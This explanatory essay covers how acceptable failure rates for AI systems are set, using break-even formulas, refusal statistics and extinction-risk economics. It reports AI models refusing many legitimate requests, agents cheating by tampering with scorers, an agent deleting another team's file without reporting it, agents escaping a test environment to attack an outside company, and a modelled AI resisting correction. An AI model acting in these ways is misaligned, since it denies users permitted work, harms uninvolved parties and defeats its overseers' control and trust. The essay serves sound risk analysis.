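# Setting the acceptable likelihood of good behaviour for AI systems

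## What does it mean for an AI system to be likely enough to behave well?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, read medical scans, answer questions and carry out office work, and all of them sometimes go wrong. No developer can guarantee that a system will always behave as intended, so someone has to decide how likely good behaviour must be before people may use the system. This minimum likelihood is the acceptability threshold. It also sets the highest risk of bad behaviour that a company, a regulator or a society will allow.

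Safety engineers have long defined safety in terms of acceptable risk. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and cites William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) for the classic version. On this definition, a safe system may still hurt people, as safe cars and medicines do, provided the remaining risk is below some limit. The definition does not set that limit. Habli separates what can be measured about a risk (how likely and how severe the harm is) from what must be judged (whether the risk is acceptable to the various people it affects). The two are easy to confuse, particularly when a developer publishes a precise percentage.

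### Doing the right things and avoiding the wrong ones

Good behaviour requires a system to do what it should and refrain from what it should not. The likelihood of each needs its own figure, because a system can do one perfectly and fail entirely at the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request never helps criminals, but it doesn't help legitimate users either.

Suppose a chatbot has a filter that scores each request for how suspicious it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. In this invented example, it receives a million requests, 1,000 of them from people who want help with a crime. A lenient cut-off blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the innocent ones, so 100 harmful requests get through and 9,990 innocent ones are blocked. A strict cut-off blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the innocent ones, so 10 harmful requests get through and 49,950 innocent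 ones are blocked. The strict cut-off therefore stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks about 40,000 more innocent ones. It is the better choice if one of those 90 requests would have produced a working biological weapon, but not if all of them would have done only trivial harm.

Developers face this choice in practice. When Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 5 model on coding requests related to hacking, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyberattacks, knowing that its filters would block some harmless work.

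How much of a burden such a margin seems depends on the user and the request. The earlier Claude Fable 5 passed requests that its filters caught to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators running one long test of office-style and scientific tasks saw it refuse about 35% of them, and another firm saw it refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, put the share of requests affected in ordinary use at roughly 5%. It accepted that rate for now because the practical alternative was to use the weaker model all the time, but called for Anthropic to reduce it to 1% and then to 0.1%.

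For a given model, handling more harmful requests safely means refusing more harmless ones, but better training can improve both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled more harmful requests safely than earlier OpenAI models while refusing fewer harmless ones, and Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 in similar terms. The developer still has to choose a cut-off for the improved model, and may choose different ones for different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as high-risk, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content.

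### Likely per what?

A likelihood has no meaning until someone attaches a unit to it. "One failure in a million" might mean per request, per hour of operation, per year, or over the whole period in which people use the system. Take one failure in a million requests, which sounds very safe, and apply it to deployments of different sizes:

| Deployment | Requests | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
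| One person, 20 requests a day for a year | 7,300 | 0.0073 |
| A clinic's tool, 500 requests a day for a year | 182,500 | 0.18 |
| A service with a billion requests a day, for one day | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| The same service for a year | 365 billion | 365,000 |

The model is the same in every row, but the individual user will probably never see a failure, the clinic can expect one every five or six years, and the company running the large service can expect 1,000 a day. If the company wanted no more than one failure a year, it would need a failure rate of about one in 365 billion requests.

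If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. A common attack on AI agents (systems that take actions such as browsing or running code) is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. At the newer rate, a single attempt has a 0.21% chance of succeeding, but an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. At the older rate, that chance would be 98%.

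Real attempts are not independent. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works once may work for everybody who learns of it, and failures then come in clusters rather than at a steady rate. Many attackers may also fail every time while a few succeed repeatedly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, shows how much the success rate can differ depending on whether one counts attempts or people. In public contests to break models' safeguards, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded at least once.

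The right unit depends on the decision being made. A rate per hour suits a machine that runs continuously, such as a car. A rate per year lets a regulator compare AI with other hazards. When even one occurrence of a harm would be unacceptable, the only suitable measure is the chance that it happens at any time during the deployment.

### A case with several units at once

In October 2025 OpenAI published an unusually detailed set of figures on how its chatbot ChatGPT handles people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations were, and scored its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each of three areas:

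| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Test responses meeting OpenAI's standard (previous version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 92% (27%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 91% (77%) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 97% (50%) |

For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. A news headline at the time, *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, expressed the percentage as a number of people across the whole service.

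Multiplying the 0.15% of users by the 9% of responses that fell short would not show how many suicidal people got a bad answer. OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to make the model fail, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, it gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in substandard responses about suicide and self-harm. An acceptability threshold would need the share of real conversations about suicide that the model handles badly, which cannot be calculated from the 65% fall without the starting rate.

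Later figures do not fill the gap. In OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, the new default model did worse than its October predecessor on another set of hard conversations, with scores falling from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance. So a rate applies to one version of a model and can get worse with the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in high-risk situations spread over several conversations had improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are again relative, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 91%.

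The 91% also depends on OpenAI's standard for a desirable response. OpenAI wrote the guidelines with help from more than 170 clinicians, and an automated grader applied them. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses themselves, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so reasonable clinicians would disagree about whether some responses are failures.

### Measured rates and acceptable rates

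Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a cleaner measurement of how often AI agents cheat on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company put each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

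The tracker labels the measure "lower is better", which ranks the models but doesn't set an acceptable rate. Users can agree on the measurements and still accept different rates. A company that gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day with access to shared files should expect about eight incidents a day at 0.8%, if its tasks resemble the test, and may well find that intolerable. A hobbyist who runs the worst-scoring model in a sealed folder and checks everything it produces may be content with 62.8%.

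Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but the range of statistical uncertainty ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer who required less than 5% could not tell from this test whether the model qualified. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests and defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model takes to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures should not be ranked alongside Gray Swan's, because the two sets cover different models on different tasks under different definitions.

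### Risk, thresholds and red lines

Some failures matter more than others, so most rules are written in terms of risk rather than failure rates. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guideline for writing safety standards, and contrasts it with a broader business usage in which risk means any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. It describes risk management as a sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad it would be, compares the estimate with the criteria, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable. An acceptability threshold limits the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

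*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined three further terms for ways of setting the limit. It gave these definitions to the 166 experts who took part, but warned that usage varies.

A risk threshold sets the limit directly, as a probability and severity of harm. A hypothetical example is "no more than one chance in 10,000 per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people".

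A capability threshold ties safeguards to what a model can do. It contains no probability, but developers use it as a stand-in for risk, partly because the chance of a rare disaster is so hard to measure. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety rules, meaning that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

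A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards or benefits. If OpenAI had treated the same hacking ability as a red line, no safeguards would have made the release acceptable.

The word "threshold" on its own can mislead, because in the survey it meant a point above which a developer must add safeguards. A system that crosses an acceptability threshold is not allowed to operate.

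### Facts, values and the people concerned

Setting a threshold takes both facts and value judgements. The facts, which can be hard to get, include how often the system fails, what happens when it does, whom it hurts, how much good it does, and how people would manage without it. The value judgements include which behaviours count as failures, how many needless refusals are worth one prevented crime, how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a daily convenience, and how sure to be before going ahead. Even calculating the break-even point, where expected benefits equal expected harms, requires a weight for each harm and benefit.

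Habli doubts that the division is so clear, and denies that risk is "an objective truth to be discovered and calculated". That seems too strong for a case like Gray Swan's, where runs with cheating can simply be counted once people agree on what cheating is. But people may agree only in part, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers did. Values therefore affect both the choice of what to count and the choice of how much is too much.

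Habli asks two questions about that last choice: acceptable to whom, and given what else? Developers build the system, set its cut-offs, hold most of the data about its failures and earn money from its use. Regulators can forbid or restrict it on the public's behalf. Users get the benefit and carry some of the risk, and can often stop using the system if they dislike that trade-off. Other people are exposed to the risk without having agreed to it, such as a pedestrian whom a driverless car passes. The same happened to a company in July 2026, when, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Habli would also include the people who bear the risk,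 directly or through representatives they trust, and would ask whether they are the ones who benefit.

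## How do the size of the benefits and harms set the threshold?

In the invented example of a chatbot filter, the strict cut-off stopped 90 more harmful requests than the lenient one and blocked 39,960 more innocent ones. The strict cut-off is better if the average harmful request does more than 444 times as much damage as the average innocent request does good. Anyone who picks a cut-off accepts some exchange rate between harm and benefit, even if they haven't calculated it. A similar calculation gives a threshold for deciding whether to use a system at all.

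### The break-even likelihood

Suppose that a system behaves well with probability *p*. Good behaviour brings a benefit *B*, bad behaviour does harm *H* in the same units, and leaving the system switched off gains and loses nothing. Using it then has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the break-even likelihood. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit:

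| Harm compared with benefit | Break-even likelihood | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| A million times as large | about 99.9999% | about 1 in a million |

A film recommender can be wrong half the time if the harm of a bad evening is about equal to the benefit of a good one. At the other end of the table, where *H* is much larger than *B*, the allowed failure rate is very close to *B*/*H*, so a harm ten times as bad requires failures to be ten times as rare. *B*, *H* and *p* must all refer to the same unit, such as one request or the whole deployment.

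The formula treats every failure as harmful, but a system can also fail by doing nothing useful. If it helps with probability *h*, does harm with probability *d* and otherwise does nothing, using it is worthwhile when *hB* > *dH*. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, a system that helps with only half of its tasks can still be worth using, as long as it does harm in no more than about 0.5% of them. The acceptable likelihood of helping can therefore be much lower than the acceptable likelihood of avoiding harm.

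### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of science debated this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". In one of his examples, a scientist should demand a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because people may die if the hypothesis is false. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, finds a version of the argument in C. West Churchman's work from 1948, and credits Carl Hempel with the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

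"This system will behave well" is a hypothesis of the same kind. In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For AI, evaluators would report a failure rate and somebody else would set the threshold. This is a sensible division of labour, but evaluators would still make a value judgement when deciding whether they have tested enough to publish a figure, because a figure that is too optimistic can get people hurt.

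*p* should also account for doubt about the tests. Suppose a system's test results imply a 99.9% likelihood of good behaviour, but there is a 5% chance that the tests missed something important and the true figure is 50%. The overall likelihood is then 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 97.4%. This is below a threshold of 99%, even though the test result alone is above it.

### What happens without the system

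Leaving a system switched off rarely gains and loses nothing, because people usually have some other way of doing the job. If that alternative has an expected value of *A*, the condition becomes

*p* > (*H* + *A*) / (*B* + *H*)

With *B* = 10 and *H* = 90, the threshold is 90% when there is no alternative and 95% when the alternative is worth 5. If the alternative is worth 10 or more, even a perfect system isn't worth adopting. (If the alternative is a person doing the same task with the same stakes, the formula reduces to a requirement that the system behave well more often than the person.)

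*A* can also be negative. For a patient who will probably die without treatment, *A* might be −50, which lowers the threshold to 40%. A diagnostic tool may therefore be acceptable in a village without a doctor even if it would be unacceptable in a teaching hospital.

### Waiting, and being able to go back

Using a system whose likelihood of good behaviour exceeds the break-even likelihood is better than never using it, but waiting to use it may be better still. Suppose the benefit *B* is 10 and the harm *H* is 990, so the break-even likelihood is 99%. A system that fails with probability 0.8% exceeds that threshold, and using it has an expected value of 10 − 0.008 × 1,000 = 2. If six more months of work would cut the failure probability to 0.3%, the expected value would rise to 7, minus any losses from the delay. Waiting is better if those losses are less than 5.

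In general, if a delay costs *c* and cuts the failure probability from *q* to *q′*, waiting is better when

(*q* − *q′*)(*B* + *H*) > *c*

The cost of delay, *c*, includes the benefits people miss in the meantime and any harm the system would have prevented. If *c* is 1 in the example, the system should go into use immediately only if its failure probability is below 0.4%. Being able to improve the system first raises the required likelihood of good behaviour from 99% to 99.6%.

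Medicine has a version of this rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat straight away above the higher one, and test first in between. The width of the middle range depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. Similarly, an AI system may need more testing if its likelihood of good behaviour is too high to reject it but too low to release it.

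Being able to reverse a deployment lowers the threshold because it makes failure less harmful. If the developer in the example could spot bad behaviour and withdraw the system in time to prevent nine-tenths of the damage, *H* would fall from 990 to 99 and the break-even likelihood from 99% to about 91%. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests would have done little harm to a team with a backup. A reversible release also produces evidence from real use while the developer can still act on it.

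When nobody can undo the harm, waiting keeps more options open than going ahead. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites a result of this kind by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, that delaying adoption of a technology can be the best policy when its benefits and costs are both large and the costs are partly irreversible.

### Extinction risk against economic growth

Human extinction is irreversible, and economists have tried to work out how much risk of it faster growth would justify. In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by about 10% for every year it runs and carries a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

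He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth the risk. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the harm from the extra risk then equals the benefit from the extra growth.

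How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society would then run the AI for four and a half years, become 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI carries a risk of 2% a year instead, the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never switch it on at either value of γ.

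A second model turns this into a single decision, with all of the extinction risk arriving at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones counts extinction as zero wellbeing rather than a negative amount, so *H* drops out of the formula. The likelihood of survival must then exceed *A*/*B*, the value of the future without AI divided by its value with AI that works. These are the highest extinction risks that Jones finds acceptable:

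| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption makes surprisingly little difference when γ is 2. On Jones's figures, an average American's wellbeing is already 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7, so unlimited wealth could justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would gradually close much of that gap anyway, which lowers that limit to 7.1%.

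Longer lives have a much larger effect, because more years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% mortality rate. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth a third more. That gain would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got richer.

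Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a much stricter limit. They compare an economy under human control, growing by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over the important decisions and growth rises to as much as 40%. They assume that if the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. In the baseline case, with 30% growth under AI, a 3% discount rate and a γ of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 0.28%. It is 45% when γ is 1, and about one in 87,000 when γ is 2.

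Much of this strictness comes from an assumption about how well off people already are. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that consumption could ever give them, so extra consumption from AI would add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value into the same equations raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to policy, although in both papers tolerance for risk falls sharply as γ rises above 1.

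The acceptable risk also depends on when the disaster would happen. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that starts out with good goals but resists correction when those goals later prove mistaken, causing extinction after 50 years. If there is almost no risk of immediate extinction, the acceptable probability of this delayed extinction is about 1.2%, four times the limit for an immediate disaster. The limit is higher because people would first enjoy 50 years of rapid growth, and the discount rate reduces the weight of later losses.

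The paper also estimates how much it would be worth paying to make AI safe, which amounts to finding how large *c* can be in the waiting rule. Even with a γ of 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year. This payment would come out of an economy growing by 30% a year, in which the remaining eighth would overtake today's consumption in about seven years. The estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that safety work deserves far more money than it gets than as a guide to what anyone could spend now.

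### Longer lives and the date of launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), considers a much larger gain in lifespan. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. In the break-even formula, *H* is zero, *A* is 40 and *B* is 1,400, so a launch would be acceptable with only a 40/1,400, or 2.9%, probability of going well, even though this means a 97% chance that everybody dies.

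Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. The comparison is fair to the extent that *A* really is low, since everyone alive today will otherwise die. But the 97% also depends on three assumptions:

- **Size of the gain.** If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the acceptable risk would be 33%.
- **Equal value for distant years.** The calculation treats a year of life a thousand years from now as being worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's equations give a limit of about 44%.
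- **No chance to wait.** The calculation compares launching immediately with never launching.

Dropping the last assumption has the largest effect. Bostrom supposes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die annually from other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay cuts it by two percentage points. But the 2.5% who die that year would have had a four-in-five chance of surviving the launch, so the delay does about as much harm as good. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a best wait of about eight months in this case, and 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%.

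In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. His formula therefore sets a threshold for acceptable risk that depends on how fast safety is improving, not on the initial risk. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the launch should go ahead at a risk of 69%, because waiting achieves little. If it halves the risk every year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 3.4%. So when safety is improving that quickly, even someone who cares only about people alive today, and values all their future years equally, should refuse most risks between 3.4% and 97%.

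Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after developers have built the system, when they can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause for months or a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the developer should use the results to set the date. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by shifting the work to less careful developers or by becoming permanent. These possibilities add to *c* or reduce the improvement from a delay. He says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

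### How far to trust the sums

Estimates of *B* and *H* for rare disasters can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true harm is between 100,000 and 10 million times the benefit, the acceptable failure rate is between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. This uncertainty matters only if the system's failure rate falls within that range. A system that fails one time in ten is unacceptable at either end of the range, so more precise estimates of the harm wouldn't change the decision.

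The extinction models are harder to defend in this way because their results depend heavily on γ. In Jones's table, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1% when γ is 2, while lowering γ to about 1 raises it to 35%. Economists estimate γ from choices about ordinary amounts of money and risk, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it may not describe how humanity should weigh a risk to its own survival.

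Past failures can also be a poor guide to *H*, the average harm of a failure, when harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few disasters account for most of the total damage. Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 do one unit of harm and the other does a million. The true average is about 1,001 units, but after 100 failures there is still a 90% chance that the large one hasn't happened, in which case the average harm on record is 1. If the benefit is 10, the break-even likelihood would then appear to be 9% when it is actually 99%. In such a case, a good safety record is weak evidence about *H* even if it is strong evidence about how often the system fails.

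Some distributions of harm have tails so heavy that the average harm is infinite, and the formula then requires certainty of good behaviour. Infinite benefits can have the opposite effect. When γ is 1 or less and AI brings infinite consumption, Jones finds that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, a result he calls "unappealing". This result is a good reason to distrust any model in which a benefit or a harm can grow without limit.

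### Future generations

Bostrom acknowledges that his calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this omission and to how Bostrom infers what people want from what would lengthen their lives. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and he argues that such a gamble would need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

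Extinction would deprive all future people of their lives, but in Jones's model concern for them pushes the acceptable risk towards zero only if AI makes people richer without making them live longer. When he discounts the future much less, the limit for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it goes to zero as the discounting disappears. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every future generation would live longer too.

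The 91.2% figure is based on the assumption that society must adopt the AI now or lose the longer lives forever. If a later launch could bring the same benefits more safely, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth a long wait, because a delay mainly harms people alive during it, while *B* + *H* includes everyone who would ever live. Concern for future generations is therefore a much better argument for delay than for giving up on the technology.

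Other dangers limit how long humanity should wait to launch advanced AI. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching it against the risks humanity faces every year without it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Whose benefits and whose harms?

A single *B* and a single *H* add together gains and losses that may fall on different people. A system that gives a million people a dollar each and costs one person $900,000 counts as a net benefit in the formula. The total doesn't account for whether that is fair or whether the person who loses has agreed to it.

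The same gamble is also worth more to some people than to others. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, someone with an average income values a year of life at 6 times their consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at only 2.5 times theirs. If running an AI brings 10% growth at a 2% annual risk of extinction, the poorer person should want to run it and the average person should not. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others, even if they agree about the facts.

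The gap can be largest between the developer and everyone else. In the example with *B* = 10 and *H* = 990, society's break-even likelihood is 99%. A developer that collects the whole benefit but bears only 1% of the harm faces a harm of 9.9, so its break-even likelihood is just under 50%. Extinction would kill the developers too, but *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should still take larger risks than would be best for humanity. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to take risks.

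## Which kinds of harm and benefit change the standard?

Imagine three AI systems that each cause an average of one death a year. One plans routes for mountaineers, who know that climbing is dangerous. Another drives delivery vans, which occasionally hit pedestrians. The third runs a power grid and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000 people. If their benefits are also equal, the break-even calculation gives the same result for all three. Many people would still want a stricter limit for the vans than for the route planner, and perhaps the strictest for the grid.

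### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept, a method known as revealed preferences. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial and error, so accident records and economic data would show that balance. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises two rules of thumb he reached. For the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. The risk they accept also rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

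Both rules are fragile. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, but employers have to pay miners something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of $2 an hour, the remaining pay rose in a straight line with the risk. For other voluntary activities, risk rose in proportion to benefit raised to the power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one (natural hazards) arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. Without that point, the power for involuntary risks was about six. The two new curves cross, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks disappears at some level of benefit.

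The benefits were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen used another method and got only about $100. Under the cube rule, this tenfold difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. People may well tolerate more risk when they have chosen it, but we can't tell from Starr's data how much more.

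### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people for their views instead. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe and repeat the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). The original participants, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, considered 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Some scored the benefits to society and others the risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

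They also rated each risk from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- how voluntary it is
- how soon death follows
- how well the people exposed understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- how much people dread it
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

Answers on many of these scales were correlated, and two underlying factors explained 80% of the variation. Risks that scored high on the first, later called "unknown risk", tended to be new, involuntary, poorly understood and slow to take effect. The second, "dread risk", mainly reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal, along with dread and large numbers of deaths.

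Starr had assumed that society already struck a good balance between risk and benefit, but participants judged the risk too high in half of their judgements. Involuntary risks also tended to be new, poorly understood and hard to control, so any of these traits could have caused the gap that Starr attributed to voluntariness. The study did support him on one point, since people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

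Even that result is uncertain. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, they found two similar factors but no significant link between benefit and acceptable risk. Handguns got the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average participants wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Surveys like these help explain why people fear some technologies more than others, but setting a stricter limit for a feared technology should depend on whether there are good reasons for the fear.

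### Consent

People who choose a risk can weigh it against what they get from it, and stop if it no longer seems worthwhile. A mountaineer has this choice with the route planner, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of the delivery vans, so a regulator has less reason to protect the mountaineer than the pedestrian.

However, people often consent to AI in name only. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes "manufactured consent", in which a company meets the legal requirements without giving people a meaningful choice. For example, someone who has to use a chatbot to claim welfare payments has not really volunteered to take its risks. *Risk within Reason* argues that people put too little effort into reducing even voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet. Consent should therefore relax the standard only when users understand the risk and can realistically refuse it.

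### Ruin and mass death

A failure is less harmful if it can be reversed (see the previous section). The case for relying on averages is also weaker when a failure would end everything. Suppose a society can repeatedly take a gamble with a 99% chance of making it 50% richer and a 1% chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies its expected wealth by 1.485, so a society that went by the average would always play again. But it would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

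*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why averages work better for ordinary accidents. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over many crashes. Chance cannot even out this way for a nuclear war, or for an AI catastrophe that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that such an AI catastrophe could come from a build-up of smaller harms as well as from a single event.

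It makes sense to limit the total risk of ruin rather than the risk of each decision separately. To keep the total below 1% over 100 releases of powerful models, the average release could carry a risk of only about 0.01%. A limit of zero would be impossible to meet, because every option, including doing without AI, carries some risk of ruin. Refusing a technology can also cause irreversible harm, because people can die without it.

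A disaster can kill many people at once even if society can recover from it. One way to give such disasters extra weight is to count an accident with *N* deaths as *N*ᵅ deaths, with α above 1. If α is 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 251 separate deaths. Some official limits on multiple deaths include a similar adjustment. The main objection is that safety budgets are finite, so spending more to prevent large accidents leaves less for preventing small ones, and more people may die overall.

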